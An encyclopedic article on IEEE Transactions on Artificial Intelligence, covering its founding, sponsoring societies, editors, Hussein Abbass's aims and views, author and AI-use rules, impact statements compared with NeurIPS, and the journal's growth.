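# IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence

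## How the journal was founded and who runs it

*IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* (TAI) is a peer-reviewed journal that began publishing in August 2020. It covers all of artificial intelligence, primarily theory but also applications. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publishes the journal, and five of its technical societies sponsor it. The IEEE Computational Intelligence Society (CIS) manages it on their behalf. Hussein Abbass of UNSW Canberra in Australia was the founding editor-in-chief, and Jun Wang of City University of Hong Kong succeeded Abbass.

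### IEEE, its societies and its Transactions

IEEE is a not-for-profit corporation under New York law, and the IEEE Signal Processing Society describes it as the largest technical professional organisation in the world. IEEE does much of its research publishing through societies, each with its own field, such as robotics or signal processing. The societies report to IEEE's Technical Activities Board. The Publication Services and Products Board sets the rules for everything IEEE publishes.

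"Transactions" is IEEE's traditional name for a research journal. In the operations manual of its publications board, IEEE (2024) treats periodicals with Transactions, Journal or Letters in the title as the main outlet for original technical work in its fields. Their primary purpose is to keep a permanent record of work that advances the state of the art or offers new insight. Every article must name its authors and their affiliations and pass peer review, and editors may choose articles only for their merit and their fit with the journal. These periodicals may also publish reviews, tutorials and editorials. IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence must therefore be primarily a technical journal.

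Computational intelligence is the branch of AI built on neural networks, fuzzy systems and evolutionary algorithms. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. A fuzzy system reasons with statements that can be partly true, such as a room being warm to degree 0.7. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, repeatedly dropping the poor ones and varying the good ones until it finds one that is satisfactory. At the start of a two-year term as president of CIS, Bouchon-Meunier described the society as a home for researchers in all of these areas and in other methods inspired by nature (*To All Members of the Computational Intelligence Community*, 2020).

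CIS already ran six Transactions. *Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, *Fuzzy Systems* and *Evolutionary Computation* covered the main branches of the field. The other three were *Games*, *Cognitive and Developmental Systems* and *Emerging Topics in Computational Intelligence*. None covered AI as a whole.

Shortly before the launch, Bouchon-Meunier wrote that many of the techniques CIS members had developed were at the core of the AI systems then drawing attention. This partly explains why the society, despite its name, owns a journal on all of AI. Her claim is harder to defend for fuzzy logic, but it was plainly right for neural networks, since most of those systems used deep learning, which relies on neural networks with many layers.

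Keller (2022), the next CIS president, addressed the question in *AI by Any Other Name*. When the IEEE Neural Networks Society became the Computational Intelligence Society, Keller thought of AI as something separate. To Keller, AI meant programs that manipulate discrete symbols using formal logic, while computational intelligence meant models made of numbers and functions. Keller later came across the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, in which John McCarthy and colleagues coined the term "artificial intelligence", and found that it already included neural networks.

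A few years before Keller wrote, CIS members had also tried to define the boundary between the two fields, but they reached no consensus. Some thought the fields were disjoint, some thought one contained the other, and many thought they overlapped. Keller advised against worrying too much about names, because CIS was "also the society of AI". Keller wrote this two years after TAI's launch, so it is better evidence of how CIS later justified the journal than of why CIS started it.

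A joint journal also made practical sense because AI papers were scattered across IEEE. Tewfik (2020), then president of the Signal Processing Society, wrote in the column *The Year of Living Dangerously* that, if the general journal *IEEE Access* is left out, just over 17% of the AI and machine learning papers in IEEE's journals came from the society. With a rival society publishing that much of the literature, CIS could hardly claim AI as its own field, and a joint journal avoided that dispute.

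### How IEEE approves a new journal

An IEEE society cannot start a Transactions on its own authority. The rules below are from IEEE's manual as amended in March 2024, and some details may have differed when TAI's sponsors applied.

The society begins with a written proposal. It has to contain:

- the title and a description of the journal, including how often it will appear, how long each issue will be and how readers will get it;
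- evidence that the topic lies within the society's field of interest and does not conflict with another IEEE periodical;
- evidence of enough interest, potential articles and readers to keep the journal alive in the long term;
- a financial plan for three years.

The society must also commit to meeting IEEE's quality standards. IEEE recommends choosing the editor-in-chief before submitting the proposal and naming that person in it.

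Approval can then follow a traditional or an expedited route. On the traditional route, the society first gets approval from the major board above it, which for a technical society is the Technical Activities Board. The papers and the board's endorsement must reach the managing director of IEEE Publications at least four weeks before the publications board meets to consider them. On the expedited route, the major board itself can approve the journal if it has a procedure on file that covers all the requirements above and that the publications board has accepted. The managing director receives a copy and alerts the publications board to any approval that seems to break the rules.

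The requirement about conflict with other periodicals matters most for a subject as broad as AI. A journal covering all of AI will compete for papers with a dozen narrower journals, and the societies that own them have reason to object. Making those societies co-owners is one way to meet the requirement, although no sponsor has said this is why TAI is structured as it is.

*IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society*, a different journal that also started in 2020, is an example of how an IEEE journal is founded. Michael, Abbas and Roussos (2023) describe its origins in the IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology in *Celebrating the First Four Years of IEEE TTS*. The society's vice president of publications, John Impagliazzo, had hoped for a research journal since 2014. The board of governors discussed the idea at length, partly because the cost was a serious concern for a small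 society. In 2016 the society asked Katina Michael, then editor of its magazine, to lead the writing of a full proposal to the Periodicals Committee of the Technical Activities Board.

That proposal went through five stages. Then, in 2018, IEEE's strategic research group conducted a market survey of IEEE readers, commissioned by the society to add quantitative evidence to a case that had so far rested on qualitative argument. Michael and her co-authors call such a survey a requirement for any new IEEE periodical. The manual requires only evidence of demand and does not prescribe its form, so the survey requirement presumably comes from the Technical Activities Board's procedures. The first issue came out in March 2020, roughly four years after Michael received the assignment.

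### The launch of TAI

TAI's own approval is less well documented, and the best account comes from the Signal Processing Society, which joined late. Tewfik became the society's president on 1 January 2020. On Friday 3 January, the presidents of three other IEEE societies wrote to say that it had 48 hours to decide whether to join the proposed journal. After several conference calls and hard negotiations, the society was an equal co-manager of TAI and a junior financial co-owner by mid-January. The finance committee of the Technical Activities Board approved the proposal shortly afterwards, and what Tewfik calls the board's "publication board" did so in mid-February.

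Tewfik does not name the three societies. They were very probably CIS, the Computer Society and the Systems, Man, and Cybernetics (SMC) Society, because an early SMC Society announcement credited the journal to those three. Later announcements added the Signal Processing Society and the Robotics and Automation Society, for a total of five sponsors. It is unclear how the Robotics and Automation Society became a sponsor.

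About six weeks passed between the email to Tewfik and the final approval. This can't be fairly compared with the four years that the technology and society journal needed, because the three societies already had a proposal when they wrote, and Tewfik does not record how long they had worked on it, whether they had surveyed the market, or which of IEEE's two routes they took. His column does show that his society, a future co-owner, had little warning. He praised its nimbleness but thought the episode had exposed how poor it was at spotting new IEEE initiatives and taking the lead in emerging fields. Fear of missing out on AI seems to have played some part in its decision to join.

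The sponsors advertised the journal in the spring, when Abbass was already its editor. The IEEE SMC Society announced in *Launching of the IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that authors could submit papers from April and that the first issue would follow in July. The Signal Processing Society also gave April for submissions but announced the first issue for August, which proved correct, with three issues planned for 2020. Three issues between August and December make one every two months, and the US National Library of Medicine lists the journal as bimonthly in its record *IEEE transactions on artificial intelligence*.

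CIS warmly welcomed the new journal in its president's message of April 2020, *Long Live the IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* (Bouchon-Meunier, 2020). In August, IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine (2020) introduced TAI to its readers as a journal for "all aspects of AI". By then, CIS had added TAI and its editor, Abbass, to the printed list of its own Transactions. The list appeared beside another president's message, *Beyond the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Bouchon-Meunier, 2020), which offered faster handling and free publication for pandemic research in any Transactions that CIS sponsored or co-sponsored. The offer was broad enough to include TAI from its first issue.

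The sponsors do not all describe their partnership the same way. Tewfik described it as equal co-management, while the Signal Processing Society, in its launch notice, called CIS the "managing partner" and the SMC Society called it the lead. CIS does appear to lead day to day, since it hosts the journal's home page and counts TAI's editor among its own editors.

### The editor-in-chief and the steering committee

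During the 2024 search for a new editor-in-chief, TAI's sponsors set out the duties of the role in the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Call for Nominations*. The editor solicits good manuscripts and helps their authors through review and publication. The editor also appoints the editorial board, oversees its members' choice of reviewers, keeps reviews on time, and handles plagiarism cases, appeals and conflicts. All of this work must follow the operations manual of IEEE's publications board.

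The editor must also direct board members to seek special issues and papers in specific areas, and give the journal a "clear, broad focus" through a personal vision. An editor who wants more work on the ethics of AI, for example, can ask for it. IEEE's rule that articles are chosen on merit and fit still applies to solicited papers, so the editor mostly influences what people submit and who sits on the board.

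A steering committee oversees the journal for the sponsoring societies. Under the call, the editor needs the committee's agreement to appoint members of the editorial board and its endorsement to serve a second term. The call gives the committee no part in accepting or rejecting papers. Because the call is a recruitment notice, it may well omit other powers, such as control over budgets, that candidates did not need to know about. Separately, IEEE requires each of its periodicals to be evaluated by a Periodicals Review and Advisory Committee, according to Michael, Abbas and Roussos.

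The sponsors wanted an editor-in-chief with significant editorial experience, the managerial skill to move papers through review promptly and a record of running an international team. Candidates also had to understand AI from the perspectives of industry, government and universities. The criteria did not include expertise in the ethics or social effects of AI. Candidates had to belong to IEEE and to at least one of four sponsoring societies. That list omitted the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, even though it joined in issuing the call and published its own version, *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence Seeks Editor-in-Chief*. The omission may be a mistake, or it may mean that the society holds a smaller stake in the journal.

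### The succession

Applications for editor-in-chief closed on 1 April 2024. The sponsors wanted the successful applicant to start in July as editor-in-chief-elect, spend half a year learning the work and assisting the sitting editor, and take over on 1 January 2025. The term is two years, and an editor can serve a second. If Abbass, the founding editor, stayed until the handover, he served nearly five years, longer than the four now allowed.

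The successor is Jun Wang, introduced as TAI's editor-in-chief by the organisers of MIND 2025's *Editors-in-Chief Forum*, a panel for the heads of the CIS Transactions. They gave no starting date, but the 2024 call points to January 2025. Wang is a chair professor at City University of Hong Kong in computational intelligence, the managing society's own field. Wang works on neural networks and their applications, has published about 330 journal papers, and served on the editorial boards of TAI and several other IEEE journals before becoming editor-in-chief.

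Wang's goals for TAI are harder to establish. Every candidate had to submit a vision statement, but the sponsors do not appear to have released Wang's. The forum's agenda included AI-assisted writing, preprints, plagiarism and strengthening peer review, but these topics were for the whole panel and are weak evidence of Wang's plans for the journal.

Wang's first term is due to end on 31 December 2026, but Wang could continue until the end of 2028 with the steering committee's endorsement. If the handover followed the 2024 timetable, a new editor would have been working alongside Wang since July. As of early December 2026, TAI's editor from January 2027 is unconfirmed.

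## What Hussein Abbass wanted the journal to be

Hussein Abbass edited TAI until the end of 2024. He described his plans for it in an interview that appeared in the same month as the first issue, and he wrote several editorials over the next four years. His earlier research helps to explain the plans because it spanned both symbolic AI and computational intelligence, which CIS members found hard to separate.

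### From logic to teams of humans and machines

On his website, *Professor Hussein Abbass*, Abbass traces his research back to constraint logic programming, which he studied at Cairo University in the 1990s. In this form of symbolic AI, a programmer states the conditions a solution must meet, and the computer searches for one by logical inference. He first learned about neural networks and genetic algorithms during a second master's degree, at the University of Edinburgh. His thesis combined symbolic and non-symbolic methods to solve a problem in heat exchanger networks, which chemical plants use to recover heat. It won a prize for the best AI thesis of the year.

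Abbass told IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine that he left Edinburgh believing in "using the right technique for the right problem". That attitude is useful for the editor of a journal that covers all of AI, particularly one that belongs to five societies with different traditions.

He then gave up a PhD in Cairo at the writing-up stage and started another at Queensland University of Technology on data mining for the dairy industry. He had to learn animal genetics from scratch. He also learned to extract readable rules from a trained neural network, an early form of explainable AI, which shows people why a system produced a given output. He finished in 2000 and has worked at UNSW Canberra ever since.

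Part of the dairy project was multi-objective optimisation, the search for good solutions when goals conflict. A breeder may want cows that give more milk and also stay healthier, but no single animal may be best at both. If *fᵢ(x)* measures how far solution *x* falls short of goal *i*, then *x* dominates solution *y* when *fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y)* for every goal *i* and *fⱼ(x) < fⱼ(y)* for at least one goal *j*. The solutions that no other solution dominates form the Pareto set. Within that set, doing better on one goal means doing worse on another, so a person still has to choose. Abbass later applied the idea to neural networks. His method trains a group of networks that balance the goals differently, then combines their outputs.

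Abbass says he is best known for computational red teaming. In military planning, a red team plays the enemy to help planners find weaknesses in their plan. In the computational version, analysts simulate the plan and its surroundings, and a search algorithm varies the opponent's moves, or other conditions, until it finds combinations that make the plan fail. The analysts then revise the plan and run the search again. An evolutionary algorithm could test a method for ordering aircraft landings, for example, by generating traffic patterns, keeping the ones that cause the most trouble and varying them to find worse ones. In 2010, Abbass and four colleagues published a chapter on using evolutionary computation to assess the risks of such landing methods.

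Abbass designed the approach for "wicked" problems, where people disagree about the goals or even about what the problem is, so nobody can write down one formula to optimise. He used it for long-term planning, strategy and evaluating new concepts, and he said it later became common in cyber security. Its main subject was risk, as is clear from the title of his book, listed in UNSW's *Select Publications* as *Computational Red Teaming: Risk Analytics of Big-Data-to-Decisions Intelligent Systems*. Abbass mostly used AI to attack plans, whereas AI companies now use "red teaming" to mean attacking an AI model to find out how it misbehaves.

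From about 2012, Abbass turned to how people work with machines, especially swarms, which are large groups of robots that coordinate among themselves. One person cannot steer a hundred drones individually, so his group borrowed a solution from farming, where a sheepdog moves a whole flock by influencing the animals near it. A person, or another AI system, then has to direct only the "dog".

An operator in a human-swarm team needs to trust the swarm enough to use it, but not so much that they miss its mistakes. Abbass's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2020 paper on how trust links a swarm's reliability to an operator's reliance on it, and a 2021 design for transparency and trust in human-swarm teams. Abbass groups this work with ethics, safety, accountability and explainability as "trusted autonomy", and says his interest in it began in 2014. He therefore brought to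 TAI a background in trust and ethics that the sponsors did not require of his successor.

### His plans for TAI

Abbass opened the first issue in August 2020 with a three-page editorial called *Artificial Intelligence: A New Transactions*. In the interview, he divided his job as editor into three roles.

In his strategic role, Abbass wanted to give readers good research that advances knowledge of AI, and a sense of how rich the field is and what it contributes to society. In his executive role, he wanted to give every author "a fair go" and improve the papers that the journal accepted. His tactical role was to keep the review system running smoothly. Any journal editor would promise the executive and tactical aims. The strategic role is more distinctive because it made showing readers what AI does for society part of the editor's job.

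Abbass's priority for the first year was to set standards for the journal's future. In August 2020, he told IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine that his goal was for TAI to be, in five years, the "go-to journal for both the public and the technical readers" who wanted to discover and understand recent developments in AI. He handed over to Jun Wang eight months before the five years were up.

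Reaching a wider audience is an unusual goal for a Transactions, where specialists mostly write for other specialists. The impact statement, a short paragraph for non-specialists in each paper, was one way to do this. Review articles were another, since they explain a whole area to people who do not work in it.

The journal's first three issues contained 21 papers besides the editorial, according to dblp's *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence, Volume 1*, and five of these were reviews or surveys. Two covered the use of AI and data science against COVID-19, and another covered detecting fake profiles on social networks. A member of the public might have wanted to read those three, but would probably have struggled with "View Variation and View Heredity for Incomplete Multiview Clustering".

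The volume fits Abbass's wish to show how varied AI research is. Its papers ranged from the game theory of delegating decisions to automatic sleep staging, and included a mathematical paper on the limits of shallow neural networks. None of the 21 titles mentioned ethics, trust or explanation, although Abbass worked on all three. However, a journal has few submissions to choose from in its first months.

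Abbass also told authors that mathematics exists for people to understand and not to obscure a topic. He asked them to be open about their assumptions and to say when their algorithm would work and when it would not, because no algorithm is best on every class of problem. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved their "no free lunch" theorems for optimisation, which show that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. An algorithm that does better on some problems must therefore do worse on others, and a paper that reports only the successes omits information readers need. His request that authors report both may have been the most useful thing he said in the interview for the reliability of the journal's papers, although it was advice and not a rule.

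### His view of the risks of AI

When the interviewer asked about public concern over AI, Abbass said that every technology has risks and that people should be "wisely concerned", trying to understand and reduce the risks without becoming so averse to risk that they lose the benefits. He expected future AI to be distributed across many connected systems, designed with its social responsibilities in mind and able to fit into human society. It saddened him that some people spent their energy scaring others away from AI. He preferred to teach students to build ethical and beneficial systems, with more emphasis than ever on ethics and trust, and believed the gain from doing so would far exceed the risks.

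He also thought that AI had so much momentum that it was "inconceivable to even think we should or can try stopping it". Momentum is evidence about whether anyone *can* stop AI, but not about whether anyone *should* try, which depends on how bad the risks are. His faith in teaching also has a weakness, because a well-taught engineer may still work for a company that rewards speed over care.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the opposite case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train modern AI instead of designing it piece by piece, and so cannot reliably choose its goals. They say an AI far more capable than people, with the wrong goals, would kill everyone, leaving no chance to try again. They want an international agreement to halt the work, which governments could enforce by controlling the advanced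 chips it needs. If they are right, teaching ethics to designers does not solve the problem, because even well-meaning designers would not know how to give an AI the right goals reliably. The best reply on Abbass's side is that engineers usually learn to make a technology safe by building it, and that a halt would give the lead to whoever broke the agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that people have to survive a failure to learn from it. Much depends on whether the early failures will be small enough to learn from. Abbass was speaking two years before ChatGPT, and his answer did not address that question.

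### What counts as artificial intelligence

In 2021 Abbass published a two-page editorial in TAI, *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, that gives two definitions of AI. Kainen (2021) quotes both in *Lunaport*, a paper on designing a spaceport on the Moon. The short definition is "Artificial intelligence is the automation of cognition." The longer one, which Kainen says Abbass added to include interaction between humans and AI, describes AI as "social and cognitive phenomena that enable a machine to socially integrate with a society". Such a machine performs competitive tasks that require cognition and communicates with others in short messages that carry a lot of information.

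An air traffic control program might project the paths of two aircraft from their positions and speeds, and warn the controller if they will come too close. The controller would otherwise do this by thinking, so the program automates cognition and is AI under the short definition, even though it uses only geometry and has learned nothing from data. The motor that turns the radar dish is not AI, because the work it automates is not cognition.

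The longer definition is harder to satisfy. The warning program probably fails it, because it performs one calculation and takes no real part in the society of pilots and controllers. It would qualify if it managed a whole sector of airspace, agreed with neighbouring controllers on when to hand over each flight, and gave pilots brief instructions such as a new heading. It would then be doing a skilled job within a society and communicating in short, informative messages.

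For a journal, the short definition works better. One paper in TAI's first volume introduced a set of images for testing programs that find defects in fabric. Such a program performs a cognitive task, but it is hardly a member of society. An editor who applied the longer definition strictly would have had to reject much of what TAI published. The longer definition reads more like a description of the AI that Abbass hoped to see, and it fits his own research, which included a 2019 article on the "social integration" of AI.

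The short definition also has the advantage of leaving out method. Logic, neural networks, fuzzy systems and evolutionary algorithms can all automate cognition, so the old argument about where AI ends and computational intelligence begins doesn't affect whether a paper belongs in the journal. But the definition is very broad. Arithmetic is cognition, so even a pocket calculator counts as AI. The definition also depends entirely on what "cognition" means, which leaves it open to Kainen's own complaint about AI that nobody has a clear definition of thinking, so it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to replicate it.

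*Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers and robots should work together, nevertheless adopts Abbass's short definition because it is simple and does not tie AI to human intelligence. The paper contrasts it with a longer definition from the US Department of Defense, in which AI systems perceive an environment, turn what they perceive into a model and use the model to produce options. The longer definition gives an official more to check, but Abbass's is less likely to go out of date because it does not depend on how a system is built.

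### Machine education and the later editorials

Abbass's 2023 editorial was titled *Interdisciplinary Artificial Intelligence Research With Machine Education as an Example*. Machine education applies the methods of human teaching to machine learning. In ordinary machine learning, an engineer gives a system a large set of examples and a measure of success. A machine educator also plans a curriculum, deciding which skills the system needs and in what order to teach them. Abbass had been developing this research programme since at least 2019, when he and Alexander Gee used such a curriculum to teach neural networks to shepherd a swarm.

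In UNSW Canberra's *Back to school* (2021), an announcement of research with the University of Canberra, Abbass called machine education "possibly our only practically sound hope" of designing AI that is truly ethical, trustworthy, transparent and reliable. A curriculum does make training easier to inspect, since anyone can read what the designers meant to teach. But a system can pass every lesson and still behave badly in a situation the lessons didn't cover, as a human student can. "Only" is also a strong word, since other researchers are working on the same problem by studying the inner workings of trained networks or by proving mathematically how a system will behave. The programme does show that Abbass wanted to educate machines as well as their designers, which explains why he put so much weight on teaching in 2020.

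Two more editorials followed in his last months as editor. *From explainable artificial intelligence (xAI) to understandable artificial intelligence (uAI)* (Abbass, Crockett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an accurate explanation of a system's output from one that its recipient can follow, a distinction that matters for a journal with public readers. Abbass alone wrote *Future Directions in Artificial Intelligence Research* for the December 2024 issue.

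## What the journal asks of authors

An author first has to decide whether a paper fits TAI's scope. The two-sentence scope statement in *Uncover New Research & Trends in AI*, IEEE's guide to its AI publications, describes TAI as "a multidisciplinary journal publishing papers on theories and methodologies of Artificial Intelligence" that also considers applications.

A proof about what a certain kind of neural network can learn is theory, and a new way of training one is methodology. Using an existing network to find tumours in scans is an application. TAI's use of the word "also" suggests that applications come second, but the journal attaches no conditions to them, whereas *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation* wants application papers that offer general insights into its field.

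Neither sentence mentions ethics, safety or the effects of AI on society. Such work can still be in scope, because a technique for checking whether a lending program treats men and women equally is a methodology of AI, and so are most techniques for explaining a system's output. An essay on whether schools should use facial recognition is much less clearly in scope and would probably fit better in *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society*.

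### From submission to decision

Authors must also follow IEEE-wide rules. IEEE's *Submission and Peer Review Policies* call for original work that no other publication has printed or is considering. AI researchers often present a result at a conference first, and IEEE lets them expand it into a journal article if they cite the earlier version and explain what is new. Authors who experiment on people must name the ethics committee that oversaw the work, or explain why none did. They must also report that participants consented, or explain why they did not ask for consent.

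Sanctions law restricts who can submit, which limits the "fair go" that Abbass wanted for every author. IEEE cannot review papers from authors in North Korea, Crimea or the self-declared people's republics of Donetsk and Luhansk, while authors in Iran, Cuba and Syria can submit under certain conditions.

*IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence (TAI)*, a page on the third-party site MyHuiban, gives the fullest account of TAI's review process. It reproduces the journal's call for papers but was last updated in July 2024, so some details may have changed. At least two independent reviewers assess every article that TAI publishes. The review is double-anonymous, so authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. This should make it harder for a reviewer to favour a famous laboratory or punish a rival.

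In practice, reviewers can easily find out who the authors are. IEEE lets authors post a manuscript online before acceptance if they add a notice that they have submitted it to IEEE, so a reviewer can search for the title and find their names. The ethics rule causes a similar problem, since the name of a university's ethics committee identifies the university. Authors presumably leave out the committee's name until the journal accepts the paper.

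The editor-in-chief is responsible for every acceptance and rejection, even when another editor makes the decision. IEEE expects the editor to give authors written reasons for decisions, especially rejections, and usually to grant requests to exclude a particular reviewer. Editors may submit to their own journal, but a colleague must handle the paper. They may not do anything solely to raise the journal's citation counts, which is tempting because universities often judge journals by them.

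TAI screens articles for plagiarism before accepting them. IEEE defines plagiarism broadly, as using someone else's text, ideas, processes, results or algorithms without acknowledgement. Software can spot a copied paragraph much more easily than a copied algorithm, so reviewers are probably better placed to catch copied algorithms. If someone alleges plagiarism, an independent committee of experts investigates in confidence and recommends what to do.

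The journal may waive or reduce its publication charges when the corresponding author, who deals with the journal on behalf of the others, comes from a low-income country.

### Rules on AI-generated content

IEEE allows authors to use AI-generated text, figures, images and code in any of its publications, but they must disclose it in the acknowledgments. They must name the AI system, identify the sections that contain its output and briefly explain how much they used it. IEEE recommends disclosure, but doesn't require it, when authors use AI only to edit and correct grammar.

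An author must disclose using a chatbot to write the survey of earlier research, but need not mention using one to correct the English in a finished paper. Many cases fall in between, such as when an author gives a chatbot rough notes and receives polished paragraphs. The rule also concerns content that appears in the article, so if an AI system suggests the central idea and the author writes every word, it is unclear whether the author has anything to disclose. Yet that system may have contributed more than one that drafted the introduction.

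Reviewers face a stricter rule and may not put a manuscript, or information about it, through a public AI platform to generate content for a review. IEEE treats this as a breach of confidentiality because AI systems generally learn from what users enter. Some AI companies promise not to train on their customers' data, but a reviewer who used their products would still be sending an unpublished paper to an outside company. The wording does not seem to cover a model running on the reviewer's own computer. IEEE wrote the rule to protect the manuscript, and it does little to stop a reviewer from relying on a private model to evaluate the paper.

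### The impact statement

TAI's instructions for the impact statement are in its author template, a sample paper whose text authors replace with their own. The template dates from January 2020, three months before TAI opened for submissions. A copy appears in the online file of an unrelated paper, *A Cognitive Study on Semantic Similarity Analysis of Large Corpora* (Nemani and Vollala, 2022).

The statement may not exceed 150 words. The template doesn't list what the statement must contain or identify its intended reader, so authors have to infer both from a model example. The example is in a paragraph of exactly 150 words to show authors the maximum length.

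The example is about customer service chatbots. These reduce the load on human support teams and are available day and night, but 30% of customers are unhappy with them because they converse badly and cannot engage people emotionally. The imaginary authors have new algorithms that solve this and raise satisfaction to 92%. Their technology is now ready for government offices, cash machines and games, and might help some disabled users.

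A reader with no training in AI could follow this, which suits Abbass's wish to reach the public. The example names several benefits and supports the main one with a number. It is also more concrete than the openings of many technical papers, which often describe progress only as a score on a standard test.

But the example mentions no harms. The only problems it describes are with older chatbots, and the new algorithms fix them. Yet possible harms are easy to think of. A company that needs fewer support staff may lay some off, but the example presents their lighter workload purely as a gain. A chatbot that engages customers emotionally could also talk them into buying things they don't need. An author who followed the example closely would write a clear and honest statement that only promotes the work.

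### What NeurIPS asked for in 2020

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI conferences, introduced a requirement with a similar name in early 2020. The organisers told authors to discuss the possible consequences of their work for society, "both positive and negative", according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021). If a paper was very theoretical, its authors could write that the question did not apply.

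The organisers did not reject papers solely because of a poor statement, but reviewers could flag ethical concerns. Thirteen flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

The best numbers on what authors wrote come from *AI Ethics Statements*, by Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021). They collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and read every one of 60 words or fewer to see whether its authors had opted out. About 10% had. The median length was 138 words, and a few very long statements raised the mean to 169. The shortest statement was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

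At least half of the statements would therefore have fitted within TAI's 150-word limit. The limit does not by itself prevent an author from mentioning harms.

The differences between fields were large:

| Main subject of paper | Mean length in words | Opted out |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 117 | 25% |
| Optimisation | 118 | 24% |
| Applications | 203 | 2% |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 211 | 1% |

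This is awkward for TAI, which puts theories and methodologies first. Researchers who wrote such papers had the least to say about social consequences, even when the organisers asked. Still, three quarters of the theory papers included some kind of statement, although it was optional for them.

Ashurst and colleagues also counted words to see whether authors stressed the good or the bad. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Synonyms of "strength" appeared about twice as often as synonyms of "limitation". They call the method crude because an author can describe a medical benefit without using any word for "positive".

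*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara et al., 2021) supports the same conclusion with a closer reading of 300 statements. Some authors left out harms, mentioned them only briefly or denied that there were any. However, 64% of the statements identified who might be affected, such as social media users worried about companies analysing their data. The most common concerns were bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Only 6% of the statements discussed labour, the concern most relevant to TAI's chatbot example.

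In 2021, after one year, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist on responsible research, which included a question about whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. Authors could now put that discussion anywhere in the paper, but it counted towards the page limit. By 2024 the question covered positive effects as well, and the conference rejected papers without review if the checklist was missing.

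### Formality or habit?

The main criticism of impact statements is that authors will treat them as a formality. Prunkl and colleagues warn that a separate section can make ethics look like a box to tick once the research is over, when it is too late to change the project. UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body, removed a similar section from its grant applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project itself.

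The NeurIPS experiment gave the critics some support. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed researchers about the requirement and found that the great majority had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Two hours is very little for a project that may have taken a year, though it could be enough for a theorist whose work has no obvious use.

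Critics also worry that the statements will turn into advertising. Researchers already have good reasons to stress the benefits of their work, and those employed by companies may also have to protect their employer's interests. A reassuring statement could be worse than none, because readers might believe that somebody had looked for risks.

Even honest authors may lack the skills to assess the effects of their work. An ethicist could not say much about which definitions of fairness a computer can handle efficiently, and a computer scientist may struggle as much to predict how a technology will change society. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British research council asked nanoscientists to list the risks of their proposed projects. Most listed minor ones such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. Some later explained they had felt out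 of their depth. The applicants who went further had involved specialists from other disciplines, which suggests researchers can do better with help.

Defenders reply that the value lies in practicing this kind of thinking. If researchers have to consider consequences every time they publish, some may start earlier, when they can still change direction. In *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement*, Ashurst, Anderljung and colleagues argue that the exercise could gradually build the field's expertise in governing technology. Some supporters in the survey said the thinking was the most valuable part. But habits take years to form, and NeurIPS ended the experiment after one year, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

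The dispute is partly about the role of scientists. In *Atomist or Holist?*, Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2022) divide data scientists into two camps. "Atomists" think that researchers should establish facts and leave society to decide how to use them. They fear that ethical tests for publication will lead to dogma, and they point to the treatment of Galileo and to Soviet science. "Holists" think that facts and values cannot be neatly separated. They believe researchers have a duty to warn the public about a new technology because researchers understand it first.

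Atomists should find TAI's statement easier to accept than the NeurIPS one, since it requires no moral judgement and a measured improvement is a fact. But the imaginary authors in the model example also declare the technology ready for government offices, which is a judgement about whether the risks are acceptable. A writer who makes that kind of claim can hardly object to discussing what might go wrong.

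The argument about habit is weaker for TAI, because an author can follow the whole model without considering who might suffer. Authors practise explaining their work in plain language. That skill is useful, and Greene and colleagues see ethics impact statements too as a kind of layman's guide to new AI technology, but it isn't the skill NeurIPS was trying to teach.

TAI could narrow the gap with little effort by changing its example. In the survey by Abuhamad and Rheault, 92% of respondents said that examples would have helped them most. NeurIPS had offered a sample statement of 191 words, and authors who did not opt out wrote 184 on average. That may be a coincidence, but authors do seem to look closely at the examples they are given. Adding a sentence to TAI's example about what happens to the support staff might influence them more than another rule would.

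## What it has published on trustworthy, ethical and explainable AI

TAI is now far larger than when Abbass launched it. In 2020, its editorial and 21 papers filled 285 pages. The December 2026 issue alone has 25 papers and fills 351 pages (6408 to 6758), according to the contents list in Computational Intelligence Blog's *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence, Volume 7, Issue 12, December 2026* (2026). Page numbers run through the year, so the 2026 volume is about 24 times as long as the first. If the other issues' papers are about as long as December's, the volume has roughly 480 papers.

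The number of documents TAI published roughly doubled each year from 2020 to 2023. SCImago Journal & Country Rank (2025), a website that ranks journals using the Scopus database, lists 22 for 2020, 40 for 2021, 80 for 2022 and 151 for 2023. TAI has also gone from an issue every two months to one every month.

SCImago's 2025 figures for citations to the journal were:

| Measure | TAI | What it measures |
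|---|---|---|
| SCImago Journal Rank, 2024 | 1.431 | Citations per article, giving more weight to those from prestigious journals |
| Quartile, 2024 | Q1 | Whether that rank is in the top quarter for the journal's subject |
| h-index | 31 | The largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each |
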